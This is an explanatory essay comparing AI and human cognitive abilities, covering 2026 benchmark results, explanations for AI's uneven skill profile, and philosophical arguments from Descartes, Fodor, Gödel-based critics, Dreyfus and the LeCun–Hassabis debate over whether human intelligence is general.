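Driving is an exception, because human drivers provide an enormous baseline. The AGI Society points to research by the driverless-car company Waymo that compares its cars' crash rates with those of human drivers. This comparison covers one physical skill of a specialised system, so it isn't evidence of how well Astra or Fable could drive.

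### Two ranges that overlap

AI systems can do some things that no person can, but they still can't do everything people do well. No person can read a million tokens in a few minutes and then reproduce one passage out of eight near-copies, or answer graduate-level questions across all the sciences as reliably as Astra. But Epoch's staff meet a standard in their daily work that models in Astra's family don't meet.

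AI abilities overlap with human abilities but also extend beyond them. A coverage figure measures only the share of human abilities that AI systems have, so it excludes abilities that people lack. A system with many of those abilities could be enormously valuable and still have modest coverage. A system could also reach 100% coverage without being humanlike, since most of its abilities might lie outside the human range.

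AI capabilities are also uneven within a single field of work and between rival models. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports that Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but scored 164 on its software engineering index, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, November 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on GDPx, a benchmark of 206 professional tasks, but called it bad at software engineering.

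### Why the profile is uneven

The oldest explanation comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1988 he observed that engineers could fairly easily make computers match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but struggled to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that natural selection has been refining sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. People are so good at the older skills, and use them so unconsciously, that they mistake them for easy ones. If he was right, the difficulty of engineering a skill should be roughly proportional to its evolutionary age.

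The robots of 2026 fit this prediction, but other abilities don't. Recognising faces is an ancient human ability, yet computers became good at it long before they could do research mathematics. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects that the paradox describes what AI researchers choose to work on. They aren't interested in tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hopeless for both, so the remaining examples make the pattern look stronger than it is.

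A newer explanation, proposed in *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026), is that AI struggles to learn abilities that leave few traces in its training data. Text and images record what people did, but seldom the thinking behind it. Someone who drafts a letter, feels that the tone is wrong and starts again usually leaves only the second letter. The paper calls such hard-to-record abilities "cognitive dark matter" because, like dark matter in astronomy, they have large effects but are hard to see. Its list includes metacognition, switching strategy when one fails, lifelong learning, finding the best explanation for something, social and common-sense reasoning, and emotional intelligence.

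They also looked at the benchmarks that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI published with their models in late 2025 and found that few tested these abilities, so the abilities missing from the data tend to be missing from the scores too. A table in their paper sorts abilities into three tiers and labels the lowest, which includes empathy and cognitive flexibility, "rarely explored". The label means that researchers have rarely studied these abilities, not that AI lacks them.

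To remedy this, they propose training models on records of thinking as well as on its results. The records could be eye-movement recordings, transcripts of people thinking aloud, brain recordings made during complex tasks, or the output of computer models of human thought.

A rival explanation is that ease of checking matters more than data. Developers improve models with reinforcement learning, which rewards the models for success and works best when a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where automatic checking is easy, and warned that the speed-up might not extend to other work.

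The two explanations often predict the same thing, but not always. The ARC-AGI-3 games were new, so hardly any human play of them could have been in the training data, but a computer can easily tell whether a player has finished a level. AI scores on the games went from under 1% to 99.9% in about six months. People have published huge numbers of research proposals, but no computer can check whether one is any good, and models still do badly at them. Both cases favour the explanation based on checking, although neither is decisive. Proposals, for example, rarely record the ideas that researchers rejected, which Mineault and colleagues think are missing from the training data.

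Mineault and colleagues' main example already needs an update. They had GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, all from late 2025, build a web page for practising chess positions in which White can checkmate in one move. The models wrote hundreds of lines of good code for a board with draggable pieces, but the positions were often illegal, for instance because Black was already in check on White's turn. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, could have tested the positions with chess software it had already loaded, but it kept composing faulty ones. Mineault and colleagues admit that newer models may no longer make this error.

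The broader claim has held up only in part. A system that never changed strategy could not have scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, so cognitive flexibility is no longer a general gap, at least in games. AI systems' failure to check their own work looks more persistent. In October 2026, Astra mistook its own faulty setting for a discovery, the same kind of error as in the chess page about ten months and several model generations earlier.

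### Success on long and short tasks

Mineault and colleagues support their argument with a calculation about long tasks. Suppose a task has many steps, each with a 99% chance of success, and a single mistake ruins it. The chance of finishing n steps is 0.99ⁿ, which is 80% for 22 steps and 50% for 69. A task with an 80% chance of success is therefore about 0.32 times as long as one with a 50% chance. This ratio is the same for any chance of a mistake, provided that the chance is equal at every step, a condition statisticians call a constant hazard rate.

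GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 had ratios of about 0.3, as the simple model predicts. From GPT-4 to Claude Mythos in 2026, the ratio has been about 0.2, compared with 0.04 for people.

A lower ratio means that the success rate starts to fall on shorter tasks but falls more slowly on long ones. A standard family of curves shows both effects. If T is the task length at which the success rate is 50%, the chance of completing a task of length t is 0.5 raised to the power (t/T)ᵏ. Setting k to 1 gives a constant hazard rate. The ratios of 0.2 and 0.04 correspond to k of about 0.70 and 0.35.

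| Length of task | Constant hazard (ratio 0.32) | Recent models (ratio 0.2) | People (ratio 0.04) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of T | 93% | 87% | 73% |
| T | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Ten times T | 0.1% | 3% | 21% |

Mineault and colleagues think that people do better on very long tasks because they notice mistakes and recover from them, learn as they go, and sometimes solve a problem after leaving it alone for a while. The 50% horizon of AI models rose 240-fold, from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 16 hours for Mythos, while the ratio barely moved. This suggests that newer models make fewer mistakes per step but haven't become much better at recovering from them.

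The figures make AI look worse than it is, because the table compares workers with the same T. If T is 16 hours for a model and 4 hours for a group of people, the curves cross at 64 hours, and the model is more reliable on all shorter tasks despite its worse ratio.

The human ratio also combines results from many people, and differences between them can lower it. Suppose half of a group have a T of one hour, the other half have a T of 100 hours, and everyone has a constant hazard rate. The group's ratio is then about 0.15, although nobody in it ever recovers from a mistake. So part of the gap between 0.2 and 0.04 may reflect differences between people, and the rest may reflect the self-correction that interests Mineault and colleagues. Separating the two would require each person to attempt many tasks of different lengths.

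### Three claims the evidence supports

The results from the second half of 2026 support three fully specified claims:

1. With OpenAI's adapter and its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra did at least as well as half of the people who tried each level in ARC Prize's San Francisco tests, on 96% of the levels of ARC-AGI-3, taken separately.
2. In OpenAI's own testing, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.0% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, compared with an average of about 70% for specialists answering in their own subjects.
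3. On work tasks from Epoch AI in November 2026, neither Claude Fable 5.2 nor GPT-6.2 Astra met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees on any task in the test.

The claim about GPQA Diamond doesn't give the share of people who would score below 96%, because the human figure is an average. Most specialists probably would, but the average doesn't prove this, since a few very low scores could have pulled it down.

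All three concern narrow lists of abilities, and none of the groups represents adults in general, so the evidence is too limited to support a single figure for how much of human cognition AI covers. It would also be hard to prove from these results that most adults can do something the best AI systems can't, though that is very likely true. The obvious candidates are handling everyday objects and learning a job over several weeks. To prove it for either one, someone would first have to test a representative group of adults and one named system on the same tasks.

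## Judging the claim that human intelligence is general

People who compare AI with human minds often assume that people are general and machines are narrow. Descartes made the classic argument for this in *Discourse on the Method* (1637). He imagined machines that looked like people and copied their actions as closely as possible, and proposed two tests for telling them apart from real people.

One test is conversation. A machine might cry out when someone touches it, but Descartes thought it could never arrange words into a fitting reply to whatever people said to it, as even the dullest person can. The other test is breadth. A machine might do many things as well as people do, or better, but it would fail at others. His argument for this has five steps:

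1. A machine needs a particular arrangement of its parts for each kind of action.
2. Life presents more kinds of situation than any machine could have arrangements for.
3. So every machine will eventually meet a situation it can't handle.
4. People can act sensibly in all the situations of life.
5. So people must act through something other than arrangements of parts. This is reason, which Descartes calls "an universal instrument".

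Descartes calls a machine with enough arrangements "morally impossible", an old phrase for impossible in practice. So his argument depends on an estimate of how much a machine could contain, not on a proof.

Descartes applied the same reasoning to animals. Some animals do certain things better than people but show no skill at others. If their skill came from reason, he argued, they would have more reason than any of us and would beat us at everything. He compared them to a clock, which keeps time better than a person can even though it is made only of wheels and weights.

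The first step in Descartes's argument turned out to be false. In 1936 Turing described a single fixed mechanism that can carry out any computation if it has the right instructions, and every laptop is a machine of this kind. GPT-6 Astra also worked out the rules of the ARC-AGI-3 games by playing them, without instructions written for those games, which counters a reply Descartes could make, that someone still has to write separate instructions for each task.

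The fourth step is also weaker than it looks, because "all the occurrences of life" means the occurrences of human life, which people are naturally suited to. The argument about animals works only if reason is a single ability that makes anyone with a lot of it good at everything. Cognitive scientists have disagreed for decades about whether the mind has such an ability.

### One instrument or many

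The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought Descartes was partly right. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), he argued that perception and language depend on modules, which are specialised systems that work quickly, automatically and mostly without access to what the rest of the mind knows. His best evidence is that people still see an illusion when they know it is one. Someone who has measured the two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion and found them equal still sees one as longer. Fodor concluded that central thought, such as deciding what to believe, is not modular, because any piece of knowledge might turn out to matter. For example, a juror who wonders whether a witness is lying may need to think about bus timetables or the weather.

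Critics reply that knowledge from outside a module can affect how it works. When a cough replaces one sound in a recorded word, listeners usually hear the missing sound anyway, apparently because they know the word. Fodor answered that the language module could contain its own list of words. That may be right, but it makes the theory hard to test, since a defender can always claim that the knowledge in question is inside the module.

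The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby argue that central thought is specialised too, a view called massive modularity. In their account, natural selection rewarded solutions to particular problems, such as choosing food or catching cheats, and a method suited to one of these would be useless for the other. They also argue that a mind with only general methods would have far too many possibilities to search.

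Their main evidence comes from a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and they show D, F, 3 and 7. People are asked which cards they have to turn over to check that every D has a 3 on the back. The answer is D and 7, but most people miss the 7. Cosmides gave people a puzzle with the same form, about a fictional tribe in which a man who eats cassava root must have a tattoo. When the story described cassava as a privilege that men had to earn, about three-quarters of people chose correctly. When the same rule described what the tribe's men did, only about a fifth did. A specialised system for catching cheats would explain the difference.

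Fodor objected that the two versions aren't the same task. In one, people look for someone who is breaking a rule, and in the other they check whether a rule is true. The anthropologist Dan Sperber and his colleagues found that many more people solve a version of the puzzle that doesn't involve cheats if the wording brings exceptions to mind. Reading is only a few thousand years old, too recent for humans to have evolved a module for it, yet most children can learn to read.

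Another philosopher, Peter Carruthers, addresses the problem of reading and other new skills in *The Architecture of the Mind* (2006), where he suggests that specialised systems can produce flexible thought together. One system passes its results to another, and people rehearse sentences and actions in their heads, which lets many systems respond to the same idea. His account gives up much of what made Fodor's modules distinctive, including their strict isolation, and critics complain that "modular" then means little more than "having parts". But he is right that a mind can be flexible even if every part of it is specialised, so finding specialised parts doesn't show that human intelligence is narrow.

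Other psychologists start from the positive manifold, the pattern of correlated test scores. Arthur Jensen took it as evidence of "a general factor that runs through all types of performance". The best objection dates from 1916, when Godfrey Thomson showed that the same pattern can arise without any general ability. Suppose the mind has 100 small, independent processes, and each test draws on 50 of them at random. Two tests will share about 25 processes, so people's scores on them will correlate at about 0.5, even though no single process affects every test.

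Even if Jensen was right about the cause, the general factor describes differences between people, not the range of things people can do. A species that could do only ten things would have narrow abilities, but psychologists would still find a strong general factor in it if some members were good at all ten and others were bad at all ten.

### Questions people may be unable to answer

The linguist Noam Chomsky separates problems, which people can hope to solve, from mysteries, which may be permanently beyond them. Rats can learn many mazes, but not one that requires a right turn at every prime-numbered junction. Chomsky sees no reason to think human minds are free of such limits, since they are biological organs too. He argues that a child can learn a language from surprisingly little evidence because the mind is built to consider only certain kinds of grammar, and that the same structure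 must make other things hard or impossible to learn.

The philosopher Colin McGinn applied this idea to consciousness in a 1989 article. Introspection reveals people's experiences but nothing about their neurons, while observing the brain reveals only physical things in space. McGinn argued that neither source can supply the concept needed to explain how the brain produces experience, and that people can't infer it either, because they form theoretical concepts by extending what they observe. He thinks a natural explanation exists but that human minds can't grasp it.

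Daniel Dennett replied that the comparison with animals fails because a rat can't understand a question about prime numbers, whereas people can state the question about consciousness and tell bad answers from better ones. Physicists also use concepts, such as the quantum wave function, that resemble nothing anyone has observed, which weakens McGinn's claim about how people form concepts. Still, someone can understand a question without being able to understand the answer. Human understanding probably has limits, but it is much harder to show that a particular question is beyond them. We would also expect centuries of failure to explain consciousness if the problem were merely very difficult.

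### LeCun against Hassabis

In December 2025 two of the best-known people in AI argued in public about whether human intelligence is general. Yann LeCun, who was about to leave Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" and that people's belief in their own generality is an illusion. His example was chess, where people have too little memory to search through many possible moves. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports the exchange that followed. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes an earlier talk in Paris in which LeCun called human intelligence "actually quite specialized" and AGI "kind of a misnomer".

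Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent. But he argued that the human brain is an approximate Turing machine, and that such a system can in theory learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data. He also pointed out that people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

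LeCun and three co-authors answered in February with *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that people define generality by what humans can do and then treat humans as the model of it. Even if the brain were roughly a Turing machine, which they doubt, they say people's finite time, memory and attention would limit them to a tiny share of possible problems. "We feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots", they write. They would replace AGI as the field's goal with a system that can quickly learn to beat people at any human task and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do.

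The remark about blind spots explains why people might feel that their intelligence is general even if it weren't, but it isn't evidence against its being general. People also know about many of their limits, because they have built instruments that detect ultraviolet light and studied bats that find their way by echo.

Chess is also a poor example, mainly because losing to a computer shows that people play at a lower level, not that chess is outside their range. Goldfeder and colleagues say Magnus Carlsen is good only by human standards and that computers show how bad he really is, but computers are just another comparison group, and a much better program would make today's programs look bad too. A task that people can't do at all would be better evidence. Echolocation, another of their examples, only partly qualifies, because some blind people learn to detect obstacles by clicking their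 tongues, though far less precisely than bats.

Hassabis's argument about Turing machines is a weak reason to call human intelligence general. A person with enough paper and time can follow the steps of any computer program by hand, but a 1980s home computer with unlimited memory could do the same, and nobody would call it generally intelligent. Following a program is also much easier than discovering the right one.

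Taken literally, his claim about learning is false. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, cite an old result that no computable learner can learn to predict every computable sequence. Imagine a lamp that flashes red or green. It contains an exact copy of the learner, and always flashes the colour that the copy predicts is less likely. If the learner is a Turing machine, the lamp follows a computable rule, but the learner will be wrong every time, however long it watches. If Hassabis is right that the brain is a Turing machine, then for each person there is a lamp like this that they could never learn to predict.

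The lamp is contrived, and nobody needs to predict it. Hassabis could drop "anything computable" and say only that people can learn an enormous variety of useful things, which is true. But that claim would be about what people can actually learn, and the theory of Turing machines wouldn't help him prove it.

### What universal intelligence measures

The wider standard that Hassabis distinguishes from general intelligence comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment can be a game, a puzzle or any other situation in which the agent acts, observes what happens and receives rewards. Their formula is

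Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V is the total reward, from 0 to 1, that the agent can expect in that environment. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The sum covers every computable environment whose total reward never exceeds 1. Each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most.

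Suppose there were only three environments, with descriptions of 3, 5 and 10 bits and therefore weights of 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. A specialist that earned the full reward in the most complex one and nothing in the others would score about 0.001. A mediocre generalist that earned half the reward in each of the two simpler ones and nothing in the third would score about 0.078, 80 times as much. This is why Legg and Hutter expect the chess computer Deep Blue to score lower than a simple program that tries things out and repeats what worked. They also note that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

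Goldfeder and colleagues reject the definition as unfeasible, because no finite system could do well in every computable environment. Their objection holds for the highest possible score, which belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, but a scale can be useful even if no real system reaches the top.

A better objection is that nobody can calculate a score, because no program can compute K for every environment. Researchers would have to use an approximation, so the formula itself can't show where people fall on the scale.

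Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, but *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that justification. The weights also depend on the choice of programming language, which affects the length of an environment's description. In a language with a built-in command for chess, chess would be a very simple environment and Deep Blue might score well. Legg and Hutter reply that changing languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, and that this number is small for any reasonable language. But even 20 bits would change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

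Hassabis is right that general and universal intelligence are different standards, and the measure supports him on this. People could fail in most computable environments without being narrow in the ordinary sense. But he defines general intelligence as the ability to learn anything computable, which is nearly as broad as the universal intelligence he accuses LeCun of confusing it with.

### What No Free Lunch rules out

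LeCun's side also relies on the No Free Lunch theorem, which Goldfeder and colleagues summarise as meaning that no single learning method works best for every problem. Ebtekar and colleagues prove a version of it by counting. Suppose a hidden rule assigns each of n inputs one of k possible outputs, and a learner has seen the outputs for m of the inputs. Then k^(n−m) rules fit what it has seen. For any new input, each possible output comes from exactly k^(n−m−1) of these rules, so the evidence alone doesn't favour any answer.

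In their example, inputs and outputs are whole numbers from 0 to 18. The rule turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. Most people would guess that it leaves every number unchanged, so it turns 0 into 0. But the rule x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 also fits, if the numbers wrap round to 0 after 18 as the hours do on a clock, and it turns 0 into 9. About 288 quintillion rules fit the three observations, and about 15 quintillion of them give each of the 19 possible answers for 0. Someone who guesses 0 must already prefer some rules over others.

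Neither past experience nor evolution can be the original source of this preference. Learning from experience which rules to expect is itself a learning problem, so the same count applies to it. For evolution, Ebtekar and colleagues imagine creatures that each follow a fixed rule and die if they give a wrong answer. If the first generation contained every possible rule equally often, the survivors of three days of testing would do no better than chance on the fourth.

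The theorem rules out a learner that needs no assumptions, and therefore any person or machine that is general in that sense. Hassabis had already accepted this. Goldfeder and colleagues also use the theorem to argue for specialists over generalists, but it doesn't support that, because a specialist also does no better than chance when averaged over all possible rules. Almost all of those rules are also lists with no pattern, which nobody could predict and hardly anyone would want to predict.

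A learner's generality should be judged by how well it does on the kinds of problem the world contains. Ebtekar and colleagues show that an ideal learner that prefers short programs, and has all the information already available, would predict almost as well as any specialist. A specialist could gain a large lead only if it had extra information about the answers in advance. Because the ideal learner needs unlimited computing power, this result doesn't prove that a real generalist can match a real specialist. But it does show that one broad preference can be enough for a huge range of problems.

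Goldfeder and colleagues make a more practical argument for specialisation: a system with limited energy has less for each task if it takes on more of them. That is a fair point about tasks with nothing in common, but someone who learns to read can use that skill for law, cooking and repairing bicycles without learning it again each time. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that learning related tasks together can help, while conflicting tasks can interfere with each other. How much a generalist loses therefore depends on the tasks.

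### One person today, one lifetime, and everyone together

Much of the disagreement comes from using "human intelligence" to mean three very different things: what a person can do now, what that person could learn, and what people can do together.

| Task | One adult today | One person with years to learn | People together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a conversation | Nearly everyone, in one or a few languages | In several more languages | In about 7,000 languages |
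| Remove an appendix | Very few | Many | Yes |
| Design and build an airliner | Nobody | Nobody | Yes |
| Beat the best chess program | Nobody | Nobody | Only by building a better program |

Judged by what they can do today, adults are general in some ways and narrow in others. Nearly all of them can find their way around an unfamiliar house, follow a story and notice that a friend is upset. Very few can read an X-ray, and hardly any can also fly a plane and speak Finnish. In academic knowledge, GPT-6 Astra covers far more subjects than any person does, which reverses the usual contrast between general people and narrow machines.

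People look much more general if learning counts. A baby can learn any of the world's thousands of languages by growing up around people who use it. Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, since the child can do less but may adapt faster. They conclude that intelligence is closer to the speed of learning than to what someone can do immediately. Goldfeder and colleagues also want to measure AI by how fast it learns, so they should find the human range impressive, even if it is a tiny part of what is theoretically possible.

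But even someone who could learn any trade wouldn't have time to learn them all. If each took five years, a fifty-year working life would have room for ten. Not everyone can reach a high level in any trade they choose, either, and adults who take up a new language rarely end up sounding like native speakers.

People are most general when they work together. Building the 747 took tens of thousands of people, who relied on centuries of recorded mathematics and engineering. Chess also changed over many centuries as it spread from India through Persia to Europe. Hassabis's examples are therefore evidence of what people can do collectively, but his argument about Turing machines is about a single brain.

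Individuals depend on this shared knowledge more than Descartes's description of reason as a universal instrument would suggest. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills died at Cooper Creek in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people had lived for generations. They ate nardoo, a local fern, but apparently didn't prepare it as the Yandruwandha did, and it probably made them ill. John King, another member of the expedition, survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. The explorers' ability to reason couldn't replace the knowledge that the Yandruwandha had built up over many lifetimes.

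A 2007 experiment suggests how people came to have so much shared knowledge. The psychologist Esther Herrmann and her colleagues gave the same tests to two-year-old children, chimpanzees and orangutans. On problems about space, quantities and causes, the children and chimpanzees both got about 68% of answers right. On social problems, such as learning a solution by watching someone else, the children got 74% right and the apes about a third. The comparison may be unfair to the apes, because the demonstrators were human. But if the result is right, much of human generality comes from a specialised talent for learning from other people, and both LeCun and Hassabis are partly right.

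Ebtekar and colleagues include education, culture and stored information in what they call a learner's "vantage point", the information it starts from. A person can solve more problems with a library than without one, even though their brain is the same. Likewise, a model can solve more problems with a search engine. Comparing all of humanity with a single AI system therefore requires deciding which tools belong to humanity. People built the AI system too, so if it counts as one of their tools, humanity can do everything the system can do, and the system could never outperform humanity.

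## Judging the claim that some human abilities are beyond machines

Descartes thought that no machine could hold a conversation, and he was wrong. Later authors have argued more carefully that AI will always cover only part of human cognition. One of their arguments, from mathematical logic, would apply to every possible computer. Others apply only to programs that follow hand-written rules, or only to systems that learn from examples of human behaviour, so engineers might get round them by changing their methods.

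Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts skeptical arguments about language models by the kind of limit involved. A task might be impossible for any computer, or possible but too slow to be practical. A model might be unable to learn the task from a realistic amount of data, or unable to represent it at all. Or the task might not be a computation. He finds a surprising number of the arguments are about limits on learning from data, even when their authors seem to claim something stronger.

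### Turing's list of things machines would never do

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replied to people who accepted that machines could do many things but insisted that they would never do X. His examples of X include being kind, having a sense of humour, learning from experience, using words properly, falling in love and enjoying strawberries and cream. He noted that people rarely gave reasons for these claims, and he suspected that they were generalising from the machines they had seen, which he described as ugly, built for one narrow purpose and useless for anything slightly different. He compared these people to English children who conclude that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

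Turing also suggested that the machines of his time were so limited because most of them could store very little information. This explanation has held up fairly well. Language models store billions of numbers or more and behave in far more varied ways than any machine in 1950, although they also needed training methods that he could only sketch.

Turing's diagnosis removes a bad reason for saying "never", but it doesn't show that machines can do everything on the list. People can make the same mistake in the other direction by concluding from AI's successes that it will master every ability. The abilities it has mastered so far are ones that researchers chose to work on, often because they looked achievable.

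The items on the list also need different kinds of evidence. Researchers can test whether a machine learns from experience or uses words properly, and current systems do both to some extent. Whether a machine could enjoy strawberries is partly a question about consciousness, which performance tests alone can't settle. The claim that machines can't make mistakes now seems outdated. Turing replied that a machine that draws general conclusions from evidence is bound to get some of them wrong, and chatbot users now often complain about mistakes.

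### Whether machines can originate anything

One item on Turing's list, doing "something really new", has a longer history. In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She said it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

Turing answered that nobody can be certain that their original work didn't develop from what their teachers taught them. He added that machines often surprised him, usually because he had worked something out too hastily. Someone can know all the rules of chess without knowing the best move, but he thought philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to assume that anyone who knows a fact sees all its consequences at once. Similarly, a machine's designer can know its rules without knowing what it will do, particularly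 if the machine learns, because its teacher may not know what is going on inside it.

A good test of a machine's originality is whether it produces something new and correct that its makers didn't already have. Surprise is a weaker test, since dice can surprise people too. The system that in November proved a 2008 conjecture about quantum computing passes the first test, because nobody knew a proof and so nobody could have told it which steps to take. Lovelace's remark that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do is still true in the sense that people ordered the computer to run the program, but that doesn't limit what the program can discover.

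Originality could also mean choosing which questions are worth asking, and there the evidence is much less favourable to AI. In Epoch AI's tests, models tended to reuse existing ideas. But this finding is about the models of 2026, and the objection is about machines in general. Most people seldom meet this standard either, so the finding can't show that AI lacks something the typical person has.

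### Gödel's theorem

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas tried to prove that the mind is not a machine. His argument uses a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931 about formal systems. A formal system consists of some starting assumptions, called axioms, and mechanical rules for deriving other statements from them. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. Gödel found a way to represent statements and proofs as numbers, so that a statement about numbers could also be a statement about what a system can prove. For any suitable system F that includes basic arithmetic, he constructed a sentence, G, which means in effect "F cannot prove this sentence." The reasoning then goes as follows:

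1. Suppose F proves G. Since F can also check that proof, it can prove that G has a proof, which is the opposite of what G says. F is then inconsistent.
2. So if F is consistent, it can't prove G.
3. That is exactly what G says, so if F is consistent, G is true.

Lucas (1961) argues in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* that every machine corresponds to a formal system and therefore has a Gödel sentence that it can't prove. He concludes that no machine is the equal of a human mind, because a mind can see that the sentence is true. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, the argument, if successful, would refute both the theory that the mind is a computer and the view that a machine could have all of a person's cognitive abilities.

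The standard reply, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam gave in 1960, is that people can see only that if F is consistent, then G is true. F can prove that too. To know more than the machine, a person would have to know that F is consistent, and people are not reliable judges of consistency. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years building a system for arithmetic without noticing that it contained a contradiction, which Bertrand Russell pointed out to him in 1902.

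*Minds, Machines and Gödel* (Lucas, 2003), a later defence of the argument, treats it as a reply to someone who claims that a particular machine is equal to a mind. Lucas says that this opponent has to vouch for the machine's consistency, so the mind doesn't need to work it out. But the opponent could honestly say that they don't know whether the machine is consistent. If they do vouch for it, the mind has an assurance that the machine lacks. Given the same assurance as an extra axiom, the machine could prove G too. It would then be a slightly different machine with a new unprovable sentence, but the mind would need a new assurance to prove that sentence.

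People have blind spots of the same kind. One example, adapted from the philosopher C. H. Whiteley, is the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone except Lucas can say it without contradicting themselves, but that doesn't make them cleverer than Lucas. Turing had made the related point in 1950 that a person might stump one machine with a question designed for it, but could not stump all machines at once, and that another machine might answer the question correctly.

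The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in two books, *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). *Paradigms for computation*, an essay on the history of ideas about computing, quotes his conclusion that mathematicians don't use a "knowably sound calculation procedure" to find out what is true. A sound procedure never proves anything false. His conclusion leaves two possibilities. Mathematicians may use a sound procedure without being able to tell that it is sound, or they may use one that sometimes proves something false. Penrose finds both implausible, but Frege's case suggests that the second is ordinary.

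Even if the argument succeeded, it wouldn't apply to everything people could build. Penrose thinks the brain relies on physics no computer can simulate, so a device that used the same physics could escape his conclusion. Lucas allowed that people might one day construct something complicated enough to have a mind of its own, though he would no longer have called it a machine.

### Which people Gödel's argument covers

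Most adults have never heard of Gödel's theorem, and many would struggle to follow the proof. If recognising the truth of G makes a mind superior to a machine, the argument directly shows this only for people who can recognise it. Lucas would say he means what a mind can do in principle, but that is not part of what most people can do, and it would be unfair to compare it with what a machine does in practice.

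Even expert logicians could not apply the argument to a large AI system. If a system's full description contained a trillion numbers, someone reading one number per second without stopping would need more than 31,000 years to read them all, and could only then begin to write down the system's unprovable sentence.

The argument also assumes that the person and the machine are consistent. Lucas admitted that people sometimes contradict themselves, but replied that they try to correct a contradiction when they notice it, so their contradictions are errors and not a policy. The same reasoning could apply to a chatbot that withdraws a false statement when a user points out the problem. Language models assert many falsehoods and contradict themselves, so Gödel's theorem sets no clear limit on what they can say. It does limit what they can prove from a fixed set of axioms, exactly as it limits mathematicians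 who use those axioms.

### Dreyfus on skill, relevance and the body

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus based his case on everyday skill instead of logic. When he published *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972, most AI programs worked from facts and rules that people had written down. Dreyfus argued that skilled people don't work that way. A learner driver may change gear at a speed the instructor has specified, but an experienced driver feels when to change and would drive worse if they went back to following the rule.

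Dreyfus's other main argument is about relevance. People who bet on a horse usually consider its age, its past races and its jockey. But the horse's allergy to a plant beside the track, or a quarrel between the jockey and the owner, might decide the race. Nobody can list everything that might matter. A rule about when to consider allergies would need another rule about when to apply it, and so on without end. Dreyfus thought people avoid this regress because they have bodies and needs and have grown up in a world they share with others, so the things that matter stand out to them.

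Hubert Dreyfus was largely right that hand-written rules would not give computers common sense. Cyc, a project begun in 1984 to write down common sense as facts and rules, grew to millions of entries without giving a computer a child's common sense. But Dreyfus underestimated what machines could do without human-like skill. A chess program beat him in 1967, and in 1997 Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by searching through huge numbers of positions, most of which a grandmaster would have ignored.

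Neural networks avoid the regress because nobody writes rules of relevance for them. The computer still follows rules for adding and multiplying numbers, but the network learns what is relevant through training. In 1988 Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, wrote that networks escaped Dreyfus's objection to rules but would face another problem, because any set of examples fits many possible patterns. They thought a network would pick the patterns people pick only if it had needs and a body similar to a person's.

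Language models are strong evidence against that prediction, at least for conversation. They have no bodies, yet they usually identify what matters in a user's question, apparently because people with bodies wrote the text they learned from. In a related prediction, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that completing "Three plus five equals" was beyond GPT-2 and would be beyond any model that learned only from text. As Guerzhoy points out, GPT-3, released that same year, seems to have refuted them.

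Later defenders of the claim rely more on the body and the shared world. In *Why General Artificial Intelligence Will Not Be Realized* (2020), the philosopher Ragnar Fjelland accepts that machine learning may seem to have made Dreyfus's point about unwritten knowledge obsolete. He answers that computers are still "not in the world", because they have no body, childhood or culture. His argument is more plausible for unscrewing bottle caps or calming a baby than for proving theorems, and nobody has yet properly measured the gap in physical skill. It is also an objection to present systems rather than to machines in general, because a robot that spent years living among people would be in the world in at least some of these ways.

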